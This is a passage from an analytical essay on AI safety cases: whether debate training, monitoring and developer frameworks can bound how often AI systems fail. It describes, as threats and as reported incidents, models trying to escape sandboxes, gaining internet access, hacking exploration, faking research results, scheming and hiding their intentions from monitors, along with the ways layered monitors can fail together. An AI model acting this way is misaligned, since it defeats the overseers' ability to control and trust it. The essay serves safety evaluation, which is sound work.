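The guarantee applies to the average cost, which hardly reflects rare failures. If almost every answer has a cost of −5 and one in a million has a cost of 20, that one answer raises the average by only 0.000025. The threshold is also hard to interpret. The cost model learns only from differences between pairs of answers, so its costs would fit the training data equally well if the same number were added to all of them. A cost of zero therefore doesn't necessarily separate harmless answers from harmful ones.

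The same cost model guides the training and grades the final test. Because the test prompts are held back from training, the language model can't pass by memorising them, but it could still pass by exploiting errors in the cost model. The proof would then still hold for the measured cost, but the actual harm could be much higher. Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a separate judge on 100 prompts. GPT-4 rated their model's answer less harmful than the earlier method's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, which is some evidence of improvement but doesn't bound the harm.

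### A safety case based on debate

All of these algorithms need a way to recognise undesirable behaviour, which may be difficult if the system is better than people at its work. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) look for a training method that would bound the share of bad outputs even then. Their example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results.

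In a debate, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct. A human, or a model that imitates human judgement, decides which is right, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. The rules are meant to make honesty the best strategy for both. In the version Buhl, Pfau and colleagues consider, one debater supports its answer with smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each.

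Their safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share *ε*′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps this share below a slightly higher limit, *ε*.
4. A system with an error rate of *ε* cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

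The developer would have to support the first claim again for every version, because it is about a particular training run. The second claim is about the procedure, so a proof of it would also apply to later versions trained with the same debate rules.

The main obstacle to the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. A dishonest debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training could then appear finished even though a better strategy was available. The developer therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial rewards. One idea is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't giving up much reward. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues don't yet know how to obtain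 a robust guarantee.

One difficulty with the second claim is that a debater might win with an *obfuscated argument*, whose flaw neither side can find with a realistic amount of computing. Human judges may also make systematic errors, which training would reinforce, whereas random errors should average out. The proposed rules are meant to make obfuscated arguments a losing strategy, but they give useful answers only if small changes in the estimated probabilities don't affect the conclusion.

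The third claim relies on *online training*, in which the developer uses debates to check every answer and action during deployment and regularly retrains the system on the results. This retraining maintains the bound, but it undermines a count of failures because the weights could change before any one version had completed 3 million tests. The two arguments are therefore hard to combine.

Online training corrects the system only after it has made a mistake. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues therefore limit their argument to "low-stakes" settings, where errors made before the next update can do little damage. Their research agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, after which the company resets the datacentre. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, but argue that effective sabotage would take many bad actions.

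Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each session, has an error rate of 0.1% and needs 30 errors to sabotage the research. It would average ten errors per session, and if errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about one in four million. But an agent that made no errors in 999 sessions and erred in every action of the next would have the same error rate. Bounding the error rate therefore isn't enough unless the developer can also show that the agent can't concentrate its errors in one session. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues rely on resets to prevent coordination between sessions, and acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets.

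The argument wouldn't work for the invented agent, because a single error can leak a customer's data permanently. At an error rate of 0.1% per task, the agent would make 1,000 errors a day. For such high-stakes settings, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues suggest holding debates about possible actions before the system takes one. This approach would also need evidence that the system isn't behaving well in training only to act differently later.

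They conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". In earlier experiments, debate helped judges reach correct answers when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this result did not carry over when that advantage was smaller or absent. Most of those experiments also used one dataset and much simpler rules than the safety case would need.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after developers have built it. In other safety-critical industries, developers use a safety case to guide decisions about hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism only partly applies to the debate proposal, which includes choices about training and deployment in its argument. But Buhl, Pfau and colleagues develop the argument in detail only for research sabotage, and leave malicious code and the agent's escape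 from the datacentre to separate arguments.

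## What do developers' published safety arguments bound?

The debate proposal is still a sketch, but the companies that train the largest models already publish arguments that their systems are safe enough. The questions from the first section about the invented agent also apply to these arguments: which failure they cover, how often it may happen, how confident the company is, what the evidence is, and what the company redoes for a new version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe their tests and safeguards in some detail, but they mostly use words rather than numbers to explain how low the remaining risk is or should be.

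### A safety case for every training run

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

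The guidelines concern misaligned actions during training, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express points out that they don't apply to a finished model that staff or customers use. A safety case of this kind might show that it was safe to train version 2 of the agent, but it wouldn't bound how often version 2 leaks customers' data.

OpenAI recommends that developers:

- check training data and adjust graders so that training doesn't encourage *reward hacks*, in which a model scores well in a way nobody intended;
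- hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to conceal its intentions;
- track how often the model recognises a test, and set limits that block further progress;
- attack the sandbox with *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training;
- monitor the model's actions, and pause the run automatically if a serious alert could otherwise lead to harm.

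thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines the guidelines item by item, and none of the items is an acceptable failure rate. Some of them could still contribute to one. If the agent recognised at most 10% of its tests, for example, 3 million clean tests would support a bound of about 1.1 failures per million tasks, provided that it didn't recognise dangerous tests more often than harmless ones.

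The newsletter's author thinks the guidelines would greatly improve current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants companies to count any harmful attempt by a model as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts this way raised the agent's failure rate tenfold in the first section's example.

Because the documentation is specific to a training run, a developer would have to produce it again for each new run. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI also wants developers to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating training data or grading other models. If version 1 of the agent graded the training of version 2, a blind spot in version 1 could pass to version 2. Tests that used version 1 as a grader might then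 miss the same failures in both.

Under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto any run. A veto can stop a run that worries someone, but it doesn't show how likely the run is to go wrong.

In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence by training and testing models on a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Even if five small runs all went well, up to 45% of such runs could still be bad (at 95% confidence). OpenAI would also have to assume that the largest run would behave like the small ones, and the emergent complexity the company describes is a reason to doubt that.

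### Three reviews and several layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) follows a model through three stages: research in a sandbox, use by OpenAI's staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards each time. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that the model is aligned. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important.

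OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any single one. Critics point out that nobody can estimate the risk precisely. Layering is a reasonable reply, because a mistake about one safeguard need not be disastrous if others still work. But, like the agent's barriers, the layers support a low failure rate only if they don't fail together.

A model that hides its intentions might get past both OpenAI's monitors and its alignment tests, so these two safety layers could fail for the same reason. The monitors work less well when a model doesn't write down that it intends to cheat. OpenAI measures how easily its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. To bound the risk that remains with all the layers in place, it would also need to know how many attempts get past every layer.

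OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of its training environment, which tests whether the isolation works against the models it has to contain. These attacks don't rule out remaining gaps. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration flaw to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a later report by IT之家.

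Some of the most precise figures are for OpenAI's response times. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

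With the same limits, the invented agent could complete about 42,000 tasks between the first concern and the stop. If it tried to leak data in every task, and its barriers together missed 1 in 10,000 attempts, about four leaks would succeed. Response times can therefore help to bound the harm from failures that a monitor detects, but they don't limit the harm from failures that go unnoticed.

### Risk ratings in words

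OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with High capability before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical level, the same standard applies during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. An outsider can't tell from the word "sufficiently" what probability of harm these leaders would accept. In August 2026 OpenAI was looking to develop the framework further, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

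OpenAI is more exact about the size of the harm. It also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, which mainly covers models it has released. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably, in a single incident, kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The threshold for deaths is far lower than the thousands in the definition quoted in the first section.

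OpenAI would have to add a rate and a confidence level to complete the claim, such as "With 95% confidence, the probability that this version causes such an incident in its first year of use is at most one in 10,000."

Anthropic's policy calls for a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the reports should cover threat models, evidence, safeguards and overall risk. They should be candid about a model's absolute risk even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, so a developer can't call a model safe merely because its competitors' models are just as dangerous. But if a company released a new version every three months, a report every six months would have to cover two versions.

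Anthropic also publishes *system cards*, which describe individual models. Its stated risk rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither term is a probability, so the change alone doesn't show whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. A rating like this can rise because a model behaves worse or because the evidence about its behaviour is weaker. The rating doesn't distinguish these causes, whereas a numerical claim would show the first as a higher estimated failure rate and the second as lower confidence.

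The change still helps an assessor who wants to carry over evidence from the old version, because a higher risk rating counts against the belief that the new version is no worse. If the assessor has 50% confidence in that belief, even 99% confidence in the old version would guarantee only 49% confidence in the new one before any new tests.

Developers publish rates for particular tests, but these are hard to turn into an overall risk. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* mentions that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, but doesn't give the number of runs. Three attempts in 200 runs would be consistent with a true rate in such tests of 0.3% to 4.3%, while 1,500 in 100,000 would narrow the range to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Even with a precise rate, Anthropic would need an argument about how often a model in real use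 faces a similar situation and how much harm an escape would cause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence. Amodei doesn't put a number on "very small", so they could disagree about the size of the risk, how much risk is acceptable, or both.

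Google DeepMind's framework relies on capability thresholds, which it calls *critical capability levels*. In the version quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, and bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan. The company therefore has to measure a new version's capabilities again, but an alert threshold doesn't limit how often the model may cause harm.

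OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes capability thresholds for the whole industry. It suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that they had "sufficient safeguards" before passing each threshold, and for the first one OpenAI would focus on how well people can monitor the model. A shared measure would make it harder for a developer to choose a flattering test. But models that predict text equally well can still have different rare failures, just as the image classifiers with almost equal scores failed on different photographs.

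### Assessors inside the company

Most safety testing takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In its policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards" comprehensive, public outside review of its Risk Reports. OpenAI went further in November 2026 by signing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

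The work of four firms is meant to complement OpenAI's own safety cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

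thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess. They don't all depend on the version in the same way:

| Claim | Would the evidence apply to a new version? |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Only if the rewards, graders and training tasks stayed much the same |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | No, because the new version might respond differently |
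| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | No, because the new version has no record of use |
| OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Only if the new version revealed its reasoning as openly |

The last two claims depend on each other, because a clean record of internal use is weaker evidence when the monitors miss more attempts. After one million tasks with no detected attempt at subversion, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of attempts is six per million tasks if the monitors catch half of them, but 300 per million if they catch only 1%.

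Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it later shelved, only about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so several versions could appear during an assessment of that length. Apollo's conclusions about the training process would probably stay useful longer than its tests of particular models.

Apollo will publish two reports that include its limitations and any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers may therefore learn that a claim has weak support without being able to check the evidence. The newsletter praises the choice of assessors, but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive,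 Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Learning from older industries

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan argue that researchers took the term "safety case" from other industries but left out most of the methods behind it. Aircraft makers justify a plane's safety with both test results and the engineering decisions that reduced each danger during development. Developers who justify an AI model's safety only when it is ready for release can't make the same argument.

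Feakins and colleagues use knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as an example. A developer would first ask how this knowledge entered the model through its pretraining data and whether it could be removed. If not, the developer would train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and record the risk that remains. A named person would then have to accept this risk or pay to reduce it further. After retraining, the record would also show which decisions had changed and which parts of the argument needed new evidence.

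They fear that AI safety cases could otherwise become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision the company has already made. They also object to specific proposals. Clymer and colleagues recommended that independent experts write risk cases alongside safety cases, but British military authorities had reviewed and rejected that approach. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

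Feakins and colleagues' critique would make safety cases more complete, but wouldn't by itself produce a failure rate. They accept qualitative arguments and expect many of the quantitative methods used in other industries to work poorly for frontier AI. Their example sets the goal that a system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", without giving a rate or a confidence level. They also treat OpenAI and Apollo's anti-scheming training as a way to reduce risk, after which a developer may accept the risk that remains. But the size of that remaining risk is uncertain because the models were aware of the tests.

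OpenAI's recent guidance partly addresses the complaint about timing, since it applies to training and requires reviews before release. OpenAI also argues that AI isn't yet ready for the rigour of aviation. This is more convincing as a reason for lacking numerical bounds than as a reason for lacking ordinary engineering discipline. A company doesn't need to understand a neural network to keep tamper-proof records, investigate incidents or write down who accepted a risk.

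David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and made a similar complaint in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants and busy airports, with enough redundancy that a human error doesn't lead to disaster. He wrote that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience keeping planes or reactors safe.

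According to Asianet Newsable, Robinson also argued that current tests can't guarantee how a model will behave after release. He thinks OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing their problems "guarantees periodic failures".

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Joshua Achiam, who works there, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct", as quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He wrote that practices that were good enough a year ago could no longer prevent serious incidents. Anthropic made a related admission about tests in a paper published in November, which argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real conversations, according to Business Standard.

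Another OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, defended gradual release as a "massive success". He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to develop much further, the industry will have learned this through gradual release. Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to spread the idea, agreed that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise. But he objected to releasing systems with known flaws, because this speeds up releases without teaching companies anything new.

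Robinson's two demands face different obstacles. Companies could hire experienced safety engineers and add redundancy now. But he also said on a New York Times podcast that alignment is a scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve. Like AI companies, aircraft makers can't prove by testing alone that they meet their target, so they also rely on understanding their designs. Hiring their engineers would probably improve an AI company's barriers and procedures long before it gave the company a comparable understanding of its models.

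### Will companies make strong safety cases in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the lifetime risk limit of 0.25%, doubts that better methods will arrive soon enough. If, within four years, a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts, he thinks AI companies have less than a 20% chance of making safety cases that strong.

One obstacle is security. Greenblatt thinks a company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable governments, and he doesn't expect any company to do this within four years without badly slowing its own work. The other obstacle is that the model might be scheming. Even if all the evidence about a model were favourable, he might still see about a 3% chance that it was scheming, and he thinks there is only about a 15% chance of getting evidence that good.

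To get from 3% to the 0.25% limit, the company would need further evidence or safeguards that cut the risk by a factor of about 12. If barriers and monitoring cut it tenfold, it would still be slightly too high, at 0.3%. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction without an unacceptable burden. These figures are his judgements, but the calculation shows that a safety case for a rare catastrophe can depend heavily on beliefs that testing does not settle.

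AI systems might speed up the safety work. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that they could add the equivalent of six years of research before the expert-level system arrives. Five of those years would come from AI systems advanced enough to need safety cases of their own, because they might sabotage the research.

He also predicts that companies wouldn't stop if they failed to make the safety case, since the necessary pause would probably last many years and ruin their competitive position. He doesn't think a company that is much more responsible than its rivals should stop, because it could use its own AI to reduce the danger from theirs.

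Events in 2026 support part of this forecast. OpenAI has shown that it will pause, delay its largest training run and withhold a model, which is more than Greenblatt's general view of companies might suggest. But he had expected companies to accept short delays, and one of the pauses described above lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. OpenAI complains that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other companies follow comparable standards.

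Greenblatt therefore sees more value in analysing risks than in writing safety cases that won't change a company's decision. He is especially interested in tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects such evidence throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to paper safety. Their reply addresses his worry about biased documents, but not his forecast that the evidence for a 0.25% limit won't exist in time. He thinks a case for a 5% limit is more achievable, but would probably require the same level of security.
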